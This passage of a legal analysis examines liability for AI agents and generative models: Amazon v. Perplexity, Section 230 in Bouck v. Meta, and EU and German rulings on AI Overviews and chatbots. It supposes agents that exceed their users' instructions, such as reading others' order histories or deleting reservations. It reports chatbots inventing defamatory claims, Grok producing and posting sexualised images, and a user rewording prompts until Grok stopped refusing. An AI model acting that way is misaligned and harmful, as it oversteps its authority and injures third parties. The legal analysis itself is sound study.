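Amazon's claim under California's computer-access statute failed on the same ground, though the court's reasoning was thinner. The state law also covers *causing* a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to one. A server that determines which button a browser presses next arguably causes such input. The court accepted that the state definition may be broader, but said the question was still which person accessed the site or caused the access, and again named the user.

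Amazon also had to show harm to get an injunction, and its evidence did not persuade the panel. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court called a worse shopping experience an abstract harm, expected customers to blame the Assistant they had chosen to use, and found the evidence of a security risk limited.

### What Amazon can still claim

The court decided only what access means under the two statutes, for this agent on this site, at an early stage of the case. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

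Lawyers writing about the case list several other possible claims. One is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case a server. Another is tortious interference, such as leading customers to break their contracts. A third is violation of the DMCA's ban on circumventing technical protections, for which Perplexity's quick response to the August barrier might be relevant evidence.

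Contract is the most developed of these routes. The court said in a footnote that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service with users. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won a CFAA ruling from the Ninth Circuit in 2022, but the trial court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A contract claim over Comet would be harder for Amazon, because its terms bind the people who accept them and the account holder is the shopper, not Perplexity. If Perplexity opened its own accounts for "Buy with Pro", it presumably accepted the terms itself.

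Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's post, raises a precedent that may help Amazon. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software bought event tickets automatically for ticket brokers. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through many of its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Either the Ninth Circuit's reasoning implies that the case was wrongly decided, or the case suggests that Amazon could beat Perplexity on other grounds.

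Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that the panel should have deferred to Judge Chesney's findings of fact and that site owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of agents, according to MLex (2026). The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns traffic between the two companies' servers, it concerns the fact the whole ruling depends on. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reported the filing and also that Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a popup about its Conditions of Use. The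 amended complaint and the block both rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

### An agent on the provider's own servers

Many agents do not run on the user's machine. Fortune (2026) described Perplexity's product Computer, which works on tasks in the cloud for hours or months without controlling anyone's personal device. If an agent like that signed in to a customer's Amazon account, a Perplexity server would be exchanging data with Amazon's servers. That would reverse the answer to the court's first question, and *Power Ventures* would be the closest precedent. As Amazon describes it, "Buy with Pro" differs even more from Comet because Perplexity also managed the accounts.

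Cooley and Wilson Sonsini both read the opinion as a warning to companies whose servers contact other people's sites directly, but the judges did not hold that such contact is always access by the company. A company could argue that the customer still gave the order. Goldman mentions *Cablevision*, in which a court held that subscribers to a remote video-recording service made the copies because they pressed the button, even though the company owned the recorder. Unlike a recorder, however, an agent makes many choices about what to do.

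Even if the company itself accesses the site, it would win if it had authorisation. In *hiQ* the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". A model provider whose search tool uses the provider's own servers to fetch public web pages, as Anthropic's does, therefore runs little risk under the CFAA in that circuit. The risk is greater for agents that sign in to accounts, and greatest after the site has told the company to stop.

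### An agent that departs from its instructions

The court attributed access to a user who had directed Comet's Assistant to carry out particular acts. The case before the judges did not involve an agent doing something its user hadn't directed, such as buying a kettle when asked to compare kettles, or getting into another customer's order history.

A test from law professor Orin Kerr helps with part of the problem. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) would treat using another person's password as authorised only while the borrower is acting as the account holder's agent. He compares the password to a house key. In one old case, a business owner gave an employee a key to feed his pets while he was away. Under Kerr's test, that permission covers feeding the pets but not searching the desk. An agent that read other people's orders would likewise exceed anything its user could authorise.

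That makes the access unauthorised, but the CFAA also requires a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer. The shopper did not intend to see anyone's order history, the Assistant is not a person, and Perplexity, on the court's reasoning, did not enter Amazon's system at all. A court that applied the August opinion mechanically could conclude that nobody had violated the statute, which would leave Amazon with claims such as negligence or product liability. Another court could instead decide that an agent acting outside its user's instructions is no longer the user's tool, and look again at the company whose servers determined the step. The judges expressly left room for a different result where a developer has more control over its agent, but it is hard to tell from this opinion how much control a company has over an agent that does something nobody expected.

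### A model provider one step back

Perplexity built the browser and ran the servers that directed the Assistant. An independent developer could instead build a browser like Comet that sends each screenshot to a model provider's API and carries out whatever step the model returns. If Perplexity did not access Amazon by receiving screenshots and returning instructions, the provider has a stronger case that it did not access Amazon either, because it does only those two things and did not design the software that carries out the instructions.

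The opinion comes closest to settling this variation, at least for the CFAA and while the agent runs on the user's machine. The provider would also usually lack the history that made Perplexity look bad. Amazon wrote to Perplexity repeatedly, but a model provider may never learn that a site has refused access to a particular agent.

If the developer moves the agent to its own cloud, the developer's position gets worse, as Perplexity's would. The model provider still has no contact with the site, so the first half of the reasoning continues to protect it. The reservation about control remains, because providers such as Anthropic train their models on browser controls they designed, and Amazon could argue that this is control over how the agent behaves. But a provider does not decide which site the agent visits or whether the developer's program follows the model's advice, and that kind of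 control seems closer to what the judges had in mind. If the provider also supplies the browser and runs it on its own servers, those servers contact the site, and the first half of the reasoning no longer protects the provider.

### Like a conduit, without the immunity

The result looks a lot like the treatment of a conduit, with the user doing the act and Perplexity passing signals back and forth. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay away before Comet's release and several times afterwards, but under the court's reading of "access" those warnings were as irrelevant as MarkMonitor's notices turned out to be for Cox.

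Perplexity would have trouble qualifying for the EU's conduit exemption, though, because its servers chose where to click. It could still win under the CFAA because liability there depends on who accessed a computer, and a company can direct an agent's actions without accessing the computer itself. The ruling would not block claims that don't depend on access, such as breach of contract or negligence, whereas an immunity would have ended those too. Ropes & Gray warns its clients against treating the decision as a safe harbour.

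Unlike the DMCA's safe harbour, this protection also places no conditions on the company. After the August ruling, Wilson Sonsini advised agent companies to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the sites their tools use. A company can follow that advice without making its agent identify itself, respect a site's refusal or behave any more carefully.

The ruling makes the shopper the person who accessed Amazon. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users, possibly under the CFAA. That would be an odd result for a ruling that invoked lenity partly to protect users. Users have valid accounts, so a hacking claim against someone who only shopped looks weak. A contract claim is more plausible, but Amazon would be bringing it against its own customers.

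## Bouck v. Meta: does Section 230 cover what a model generates?

The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity by treating its Assistant as a tool and the shopper as the person using it. Meta had made a similar argument against victims of an investment fraud, who sued it over ads that its AI tools had allegedly helped to write. In March 2026 a federal trial judge in the same circuit refused to treat the words as solely those of the scammers who had asked for them. The hacking law in Perplexity's case depends on who entered a computer, and the Ninth Circuit named one person. But Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the law that overruled Prodigy, depends on who is responsible for content "in whole or in part", so several parties can be responsible at once.

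### Three elements and a moderation clause

The main protection, section 230(c)(1), has three elements. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information must come from "another information content provider". The defendant's knowledge is irrelevant, so the statute protects a service far more than the distributor's rule protected CompuServe. The statute does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it played no part in Cox's case.

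A model API easily meets the first element. The definition covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server, and *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) concludes that it almost certainly includes AI services sold through an API.

The second element excludes some claims about what a company did or designed from Section 230's protection. For example, Henderson and colleagues cite a Georgia case that allowed a claim against Snapchat over a "speed filter" that allegedly encouraged users to speed.

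The third element causes most of the difficulty for AI. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a company that wrote part of an unlawful message cannot claim the message came entirely from someone else. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the company contributed materially to what makes the content illegal. Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, lost its protection to the extent that it had asked its users legally problematic questions. Correcting users' spelling would not have removed that protection.

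Section 230(c)(1) mostly covers what a service leaves up, while a separate clause, section 230(c)(2), protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers objectionable. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit said that even a company that helped to develop the content can rely on section 230(c)(2). A model provider that blocks its own model's output could therefore probably use that clause as a defense if a customer sues over the blocking.

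### Ads that Meta's tools helped to write

*Bouck v. Meta Platforms* arose from a pump-and-dump in shares of China Liberal Education Holdings. In this kind of fraud, promoters talk up a cheap share and sell their own holdings to the people they have persuaded. The victims clicked on Facebook and Instagram ads that led to WhatsApp groups, where the scammers talked them into buying. Some ads showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, apparently promoting free trading lessons that promised daily returns of 30 to 40%. The shares ended up nearly worthless.

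The plaintiffs' argument relied on three tools that Meta offers advertisers. Flexible Format picks the images and layout that Meta predicts will perform best. Dynamic Creative recombines an advertiser's pictures, text and audio into many versions of an ad. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter images. According to the complaint, the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 variations of the Subramanian ads.

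On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court for northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) excerpts his reasoning. Meta had argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers alone had supplied the offending content. In response, Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool repeated the phrase and added new lines, including an invitation to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". In Seeborg's words, "it was all Meta". He accepted that the tools would have produced nothing without the scammers' "inspiration", but held that the language was Meta's creation.

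The experiment is good evidence that the tool can add factual claims of its own. The journalist supplied an absurd promise, and the tool added the claim that a proven system existed. The experiment is weaker evidence about the ads that deceived these plaintiffs, since the scammers may have written every false statement in them and used the tools for backgrounds and layouts. Seeborg did not have to decide whether they did, because at the pleading stage a judge takes the complaint's allegations as true.

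### When automated review counts as knowledge

Even without Section 230 protecting Meta, the plaintiffs still had to state a claim. They alleged, among other things, aiding and abetting fraud, which in California requires knowledge of the particular wrong and substantial assistance with it. Seeborg agreed with Meta that knowing about fraud on its platforms in general was not enough. But the ads had gone through Meta's review system, and he found them so "facially ridiculous" that a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent. Meta argued that software did most of the reviewing. Seeborg called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software.

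Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that the court's reasoning penalises Meta for having automated review instead of no review, which was also the complaint about the Prodigy ruling. Eric Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thinks the judge gave a superficial answer to the question of when a machine's processing amounts to a company's knowledge.

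Under Seeborg's second theory, which does not involve review, Meta might have learned of the fraud when a scammer asked the tool for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and the promise of enormous returns. This theory matters more to a model provider, which receives every instruction to its model this way. A provider that switched off its misuse filters would still face the theory, although plaintiffs would lose records that help them prove it.

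### How the plaintiffs lost anyway

Meta then used the March ruling against the plaintiffs. It argued that if it had helped to create false statements that led people to buy shares, the suit was really about securities fraud. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars certain securities-fraud suits brought under state law. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on 11 June. He wrote that the plaintiffs were "trying to have it both ways" by saying that Meta's statements had drawn them into the scheme but had not mattered to their decision to buy. In July another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits for the same reason.

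Goldman doubts that the plaintiffs will try a federal securities claim, which is hard to plead. The March reasoning on Section 230 therefore stands, but no jury will decide the facts behind it, and an appeals court is unlikely to review it through this case. It does not bind other judges, but they may find it persuasive. The securities statute would not protect a model provider whose customer's agent sent a fake invoice or a libelous message.

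### Promoting, moderating and writing

Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, another case about ads for Chinese penny stocks, on the day he decided *Bouck*. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. He held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had chosen the false endorsements, and Meta's tools for spreading them were "content neutral". In *Bouck*, by contrast, Meta's AI had allegedly developed the ads' content.

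Other courts have treated amplification differently. In 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when its recommendation algorithm showed a child a video of a "Blackout Challenge", in which children choked themselves. An agent that chooses who receives a message does something similar, so the outcome could depend on where the victim sues.

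Seeborg built on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024). Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, had been finding his face in fraudulent cryptocurrency ads on Facebook since 2019 and had repeatedly asked the company to act. A California state court dismissed his suit in 2022, mainly because of Section 230. After he amended it and Meta moved it to federal court, a judge let part of it continue because the parties disagreed about how far Meta's systems determined the finished ads' appearance. Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* calls that opinion "surprising and troubling". The judge went further than *Bouck* in one respect, accepting that optimising an ad's appearance could be a material contribution even without new false text.

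According to Crowell's law firm briefing *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the court in *Ryan v. X Corp.*, decided in the same district in December 2024, found that a platform does not lose Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate other people's posts. It also found that no authority supported the opposite view.

*Ryan* and *Bouck* are easy to reconcile for a social network that uses one model to remove posts and another to write ads. They are harder to reconcile for a model provider, which moderates and generates text in the same exchange. When its classifier scans a customer's prompt, the provider is moderating somebody else's words, as in *Ryan*, but its model then writes the reply. If a court holds that the reply is the provider's own content, the scan could become evidence of knowledge, as the ad review did in *Bouck*. Section 230 would then protect the provider's decision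 to screen, but would not protect it from what the screening revealed.

### Whose words does a model produce?

Christopher Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that somebody later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense", Reason reports. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point that year during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content.

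Henderson and colleagues mostly agree but think the answer depends on the system's design. Section 230 is unlikely to cover most of what a plain language model writes, because the model produces new sentences. A system that may only quote other people's text looks more like a search engine, and courts have protected the snippets that search engines display. Systems that look up documents and paraphrase them fall in between, because they can add claims that none of the documents contain. The training method also matters, because a company that pays contractors to write example answers looks more like a publisher than one that relies on its users' ratings. Relying on those ratings lets users push the model into bad behaviour, so the safer way of training may weaken the legal defence.

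On the other side, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that a generative tool is as neutral as the tools courts have already protected, because its output depends on what the user types and it works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Jess Miers, writing on Techdirt in 2023, argued more broadly that Section 230 should protect generative AI, in part because its output derives from text that other people wrote.

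The argument from neutrality is strong when someone asks for specific unlawful words and gets them. It is weaker when the tool adds a false claim, since working the same way for everybody does not explain where the claim came from. Many of the protected tools left the final choice of words to a person. Google's keyword suggestions, for instance, appeared in an ad only if the advertiser picked them. An advertiser can at least choose among the versions that Advantage+ Creative offers, but an agent often sends what the model wrote before anyone has read it, which makes its messages a harder case for the provider than Meta's ads were.

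Deriving from other people's text isn't enough to make a model's output their content. Every human writer learned from what others wrote, and a newspaper is still liable for its articles. The law professor Eugene Volokh objects that treating the output as other people's content would also leave some victims with nobody to sue. With an ordinary libel online, Section 230 shields the website, but the injured person can still sue the author. When a chatbot invents a libel, immunity for its developer would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone", as Reason quotes him.

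Reason also raises the possibility that the chatbot itself could be the separate content provider. The statute defines that provider as a "person or entity", and the Ninth Circuit has since called Perplexity's Assistant "a tool, not a person" under the hacking law. A court that followed it would have to look for a person or company responsible for the words. German courts have attributed AI output to the AI provider under German law.

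### Three things an agent might send

Suppose Maria has a bad dinner, writes a review herself and tells her agent to post it. The model returns a call to a posting tool that contains her text. If the review is defamatory, the defamation is Maria's, and the provider should keep its Section 230 defence whichever side is right about generated text. Henderson and colleagues compare a model that reuses its user's text to a platform that copies what users provide. But copying is only safe if it preserves the meaning. One system in their article answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting the part of a medical website that listed what not to do.

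Or Maria might type a single line, "post a review saying the food was cold", and the model might write three paragraphs, including an invented waiter who admitted that the kitchen reused leftovers. On Cox's view the provider has no defence for any of it. On the neutral-tool view the whole review is Maria's, because she asked for it. The material-contribution test treats the two claims separately. Maria supplied the claim about cold food, but the model invented the one about leftovers, so under *Bouck* the provider would probably lose its defence for the second claim. The outcome is less clear if Maria supplies the lie about leftovers and the model only phrases it well. *Bouck* suggests that generated wording is the company's creation, but the test concerns the source of the illegality, which in that case is Maria.

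Finally, the agent might get into the restaurant's booking system and delete other people's reservations. The owner's complaint would be about lost bookings, and nobody would have read the model's command as a statement. Such a claim does not obviously treat the provider as a publisher or speaker, so the Section 230 defense may fail at the second element, before a court asks who created the command. A provider could reply that it only sent text, which the developer's program executed. That is true of most tool calls, but it helps less than it seems to, because if the command counts as information, a court has to ask who created it, and usually the provider's model did. The reply works best where the operator dictated the exact command and the model passed it on.

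This matters because many of the harms people fear from agents come from actions, such as transferring money or breaking into a server. Even a court that fully accepted the neutral-tool view might find that Section 230 did not cover those actions. The provider would then have to rely on ordinary defenses, for example that it was not negligent or that someone else caused the damage.

Others in the chain may have a stronger Section 230 defence than the model provider. Henderson and colleagues note that a service hosting only other companies' models likely has immunity even if the models' creators do not. That would help a cloud company reselling a model. The website that displays Maria's review has the traditional defence, whoever wrote the review. The agent developer's position depends on its standing instructions to the model. A developer who told the model to make every review as damaging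 as possible would have contributed to the illegality.

### Chatbots and image generators in court

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects the developer of a chatbot or image generator from claims over its output. On 3 August 2026, Crowell called the question an issue of first impression. Courts have ruled in several AI cases on other grounds. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reported that in May 2025 a federal judge declined, for the time being, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected by the First Amendment, in a suit alleging that they had driven a teenager to suicide. The same month, OpenAI won a libel case in Georgia under ordinary principles of fault. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and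 that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent.

On 24 July 2026, Google failed to get a similar suit ended early, in which the activist Robby Starbuck is suing over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

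The suits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, are the most likely to produce a ruling. In January 2026 a South Carolina woman posted a clothed photograph of herself on X, and by the next day Grok had turned it into a picture of her in a revealing bikini and posted it publicly. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the proposed class action she now leads in California. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over sexual images made from their photographs, and *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identified their case as a possible test of Section 230. By August, two Arkansas families and a British member of parliament had also sued.

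So far, the parties in the American cases have mostly fought over where to hold them. In July a New York judge refused to delay the transfer of one suit to Texas, Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported. In September a California judge declined to pause a proposed class action by women or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Some plaintiffs try to get around Section 230 by arguing that Grok is a defective product, which makes their claim about design. A proposed class action filed in August alleges that xAI reuses abusive images from Grok to train it further, Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reported. If that is true, xAI would find it harder to say that the content came only from users.

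xAI has given its own account of who is responsible by suing one of its users. In July it accused a man of opening accounts under false names and rewording his prompts until Grok stopped refusing to make sexual images from ordinary photographs, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. That is the neutral-tool argument in its most sympathetic form, with a user who wanted the illegal content and worked to get it. It fits badly with the South Carolina woman's case, in which Grok both made the picture and published it.

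xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI "nudification" tools under the First Amendment. In the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state replied that any speech rights in the images belong to Grok's users, not xAI. This argument helps Minnesota defend its law, but it reverses the usual positions, because it is close to what xAI would need to show under Section 230. In September, a trial judge refused to block the law but did not decide the speech question, as Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. A federal appeals court has since put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

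An appeals court may take a while to reach the Section 230 question. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the statute is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230* (2026), argues that this removes most of the law's value, which lay in ending weak cases early. Defendants can usually appeal at once when a trial judge denies them immunity from suit, but must wait for a final judgment when the judge rejects an ordinary defence. An AI company that loses on Section 230 in California may therefore have to go through discovery and trial, or settle, before the Ninth Circuit considers whose words a model produces.

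## The EU host exemption: the Munich ruling and the ChatGPT designation

On 28 May 2026, a court in Munich held that Google's AI-written search summaries are Google's own statements, so the EU's exemption for hosts does not cover them. On 31 August, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine and placed it under the strictest tier of the EU's internet rules. Neither decision concerned a bare model API, whose status depends on what the exemptions require.

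### What a conduit, a cache and a host must do

The EU first wrote the three exemptions into its e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and carried them over almost unchanged into the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Under Article 4 of the DSA, a conduit must not start the transmission, choose its recipient, or select or change the information it carries. Under Article 5, a cache must leave its copies unaltered and follow the source's rules on access and updating.

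Article 6 covers hosts, which lose the exemption if they actually know that something they store is illegal and do not promptly remove it or block access to it. For damages claims, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. The exemption does not apply when the customer acts under the host's authority or control.

All three exemptions assume that the information came from somebody else. *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI*, a thesis by Ershad Tavanadoost (2026), traces them to a time when online services mostly passed on or stored other people's material, and a provider's role could be called technical, automatic and passive. Recital 18 of the DSA makes the assumption explicit by excluding from the exemptions any information that the provider supplies itself. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before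 a law's articles, and courts use them to interpret it.)

An exemption also does not stop a court from ordering a provider to end or prevent an infringement. Article 6(4) preserves that power for hosts, and the Munich court cited it because the plaintiffs sought an order rather than money.

### What a host finds when it looks

Article 7 deals with the problem the Prodigy ruling created in America. A provider does not lose its exemption solely because it looks for illegal content on its own initiative, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. Article 8 adds that EU countries may not impose a general duty to monitor what customers transmit or store, or to search for signs of illegal activity, but courts can still issue specific orders. In 2019, in a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove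 posts identical or equivalent to one already found illegal.

Article 7 does not excuse a host from acting on illegal content it finds through voluntary checks. Article 6 does not distinguish between ways of learning about illegal content, and recital 22 lists a host's own investigations, alongside notices from outsiders, as a way to obtain actual knowledge. Under the older directive, the Court of Justice also counted a marketplace's own investigation as one way it could become aware of illegal sales (*L'Oréal v eBay*, 2011). A host that scans its servers, finds a fraudulent page and leaves it up can lose the exemption for that page, though not for everything else it stores.

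Under recital 22, a host does not know about a particular illegal item merely because it knows its service is also used for illegal material. Similarly, in *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg accepted that general knowledge of fraud on Meta's platforms would not make Meta liable for aiding it.

The law is less clear when software flags an item and no person looks at the flag, because the DSA does not specify whether a classifier's score counts as knowledge. Under Article 16, a notice from an outsider gives a host knowledge if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The test in *L'Oréal* was whether a diligent business should have realised that the activity was illegal. On either test, a high score on an obvious scam would probably count as knowledge, whereas a weak score on a disputed statement about a company would not. A host that searches more will have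 more findings to act on, which gives it some reason to search less.

### Google's answer about a publisher

The Munich plaintiffs were a publishing house with twelve imprints and one of its subsidiaries, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of the group's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the links, an AI Overview began with "Yes" and said there were indications of scams. It linked the publishers to unrelated businesses, described subscription traps and bills for services supposedly agreed in phone calls that never took place, and ended with advice for victims. One of its sources was a law firm's warning about a different business.

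The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind.

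German law has two categories for those who infringe someone's rights in this way, and neither requires fault. A direct interferer causes the harm through its own conduct. An indirect interferer contributes to harm that someone else causes, and courts usually require it to act only after a notice. Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts had long treated search engines as indirect interferers. Google argued that it was also an indirect interferer, and that the complaint had not shown an obvious infringement.

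The court held in LG München I (2026) that Google was a direct interferer. An ordinary results page shows links and short extracts, but the overview confirmed the user's suspicion, arranged the alleged misconduct under its own headings and recommended what to do. The judges gave most weight to claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the suspect businesses, so that connection was a new statement. The judges attributed it to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone had influence over its algorithms.

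Google relied on two judgments of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court ruled that a search engine has to act only after a specific notice of an obvious infringement. It reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that they have no contact with the people who wrote the pages they find. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to overviews, because people can find their way with links alone and Google can check an overview against the pages it is based on without contacting anybody. In 2013 the same court had held that Google was responsible in principle for the search terms its autocomplete suggested, but only once it knew of a possible infringement. The Munich judges distinguished that case because an overview answers the user's question rather than suggesting one.

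Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared this situation to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold a paper liable for a misleading headline that makes complete sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

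Their last argument was that victims might have no remedy if Google had to act only on obvious infringements. Someone harmed by a less obvious falsehood could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the statement, and Google would not have to do anything. This is close to Eugene Volokh's objection to giving chatbots immunity under Section 230. The argument is strongest where the system has invented something, as it had here, and weaker where it repeats a false claim that someone else published.

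### How far the Munich ruling goes

The court refused Google the DSA's exemption for hosts in a single sentence. Google could not rely on Article 6(1) because it was not acting only as a host. It also could not rely on the notice-and-takedown rule for search engines. The court did not separately analyse what Google had stored, or for whom. The ruling's authority on the EU exemption therefore comes from its longer reasoning about attribution, which is a matter of German law.

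Calling Google a direct interferer also made less difference than it might seem, because the judges were willing to consider requiring Google to check an overview only after someone has complained. They did not have to decide this, since the publishers had complained twice, but they rejected Google's attempt to limit the duty to obvious infringements. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of recent rulings, suggests that this duty to check may matter more to search companies than the attribution of the text. A model that answers without consulting any web pages would be harder to check this way, because there would be no sources to compare with its answer.

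The burden of proof could matter just as much. For most of the damaging factual claims, Google had to prove they were true. It submitted negative customer reviews, but the court said that anonymous reviews did not establish the facts and that neither Google nor its AI appeared to have tested them. The judges also gave the overview's opinions less protection under freedom of opinion because an algorithm had generated them and they did not express anyone's conviction.

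Changing the answer did not end the case. Unlike a post that a host has deleted, an AI Overview is generated afresh, and the court could not rule out that the same claims would return. Because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty, the court imposed an order that was not limited to Germany and was enforceable by fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The order is interim, and the court awarded no damages. It also rejected two of the publishers' requests because they had not shown that the claim about working with a debt-collection business was false, and because one of the statements they challenged did not appear in the overviews. *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"* (Becker and Hill, 2026) reports that Google has indicated it will appeal.

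### Perfume copies in Berlin

Four days later, another German court took a very different view of the same kind of product. A perfume company had sued because AI summaries listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers when users asked for "scent twins" of well-known perfumes. The court refused an injunction (LG Berlin II, 2026). It thought a reasonably attentive user would see the summaries as a new format for search results and would not expect the operator to be creating its own content. In the court's view, the operator provided the technical conditions for presenting other people's material and did not control what the material said.

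The rulings differ partly because the two courts applied different law. Trade-mark law prohibits certain "uses" of a protected name, and a company uses a name only if it does so in its own commercial communication. An operator can therefore be responsible for a sentence that contains a brand name without "using" the name in the trade-mark sense. The Berlin court did not apply the DSA, and the perfume company had said that its case did not depend on a failure to act after notice.

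The facts also differed, because the websites behind the Berlin summaries did compare the perfumes, whereas the connection in the Munich overview was made up. The two courts also disagree about how these systems work. According to the Berlin judges, the content of a summary depends exclusively on which published information fits the user's query. That fairly describes a summary that works as intended, but it cannot account for the Munich overview. Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to the traditional separation of intermediaries from content providers, and worries that the Munich approach would encourage companies to block too much.

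### Grok's account and a clinic's chatbot

In the other German cases, the defendant put a chatbot's words before the public under its own name. On 23 September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court granted Campact, a German campaigning association, a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok published a false statement about the association on X. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on the @grok account, which it ran, even though a machine had written the post. Readers might even give the post more credit because Grok had claimed that its statements were based on facts. xAI had to prove that the statement was true but offered no evidence.

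xAI both trained the model and ran the account, so the Hamburg court had no reason to separate those roles. In Hamm they were separate. Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. Asked in April 2025 whether its two directors, known on social media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes. They were not. It also gave them specialist titles that do not exist.

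A consumer association sued Aesthetify, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company. Aesthetify had argued that an outside firm built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's own texts, which did not contain the disputed claim. The court regarded the chatbot as a tool that Aesthetify used to talk to customers and could control. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the decision to the Canadian one against Air Canada, because both rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

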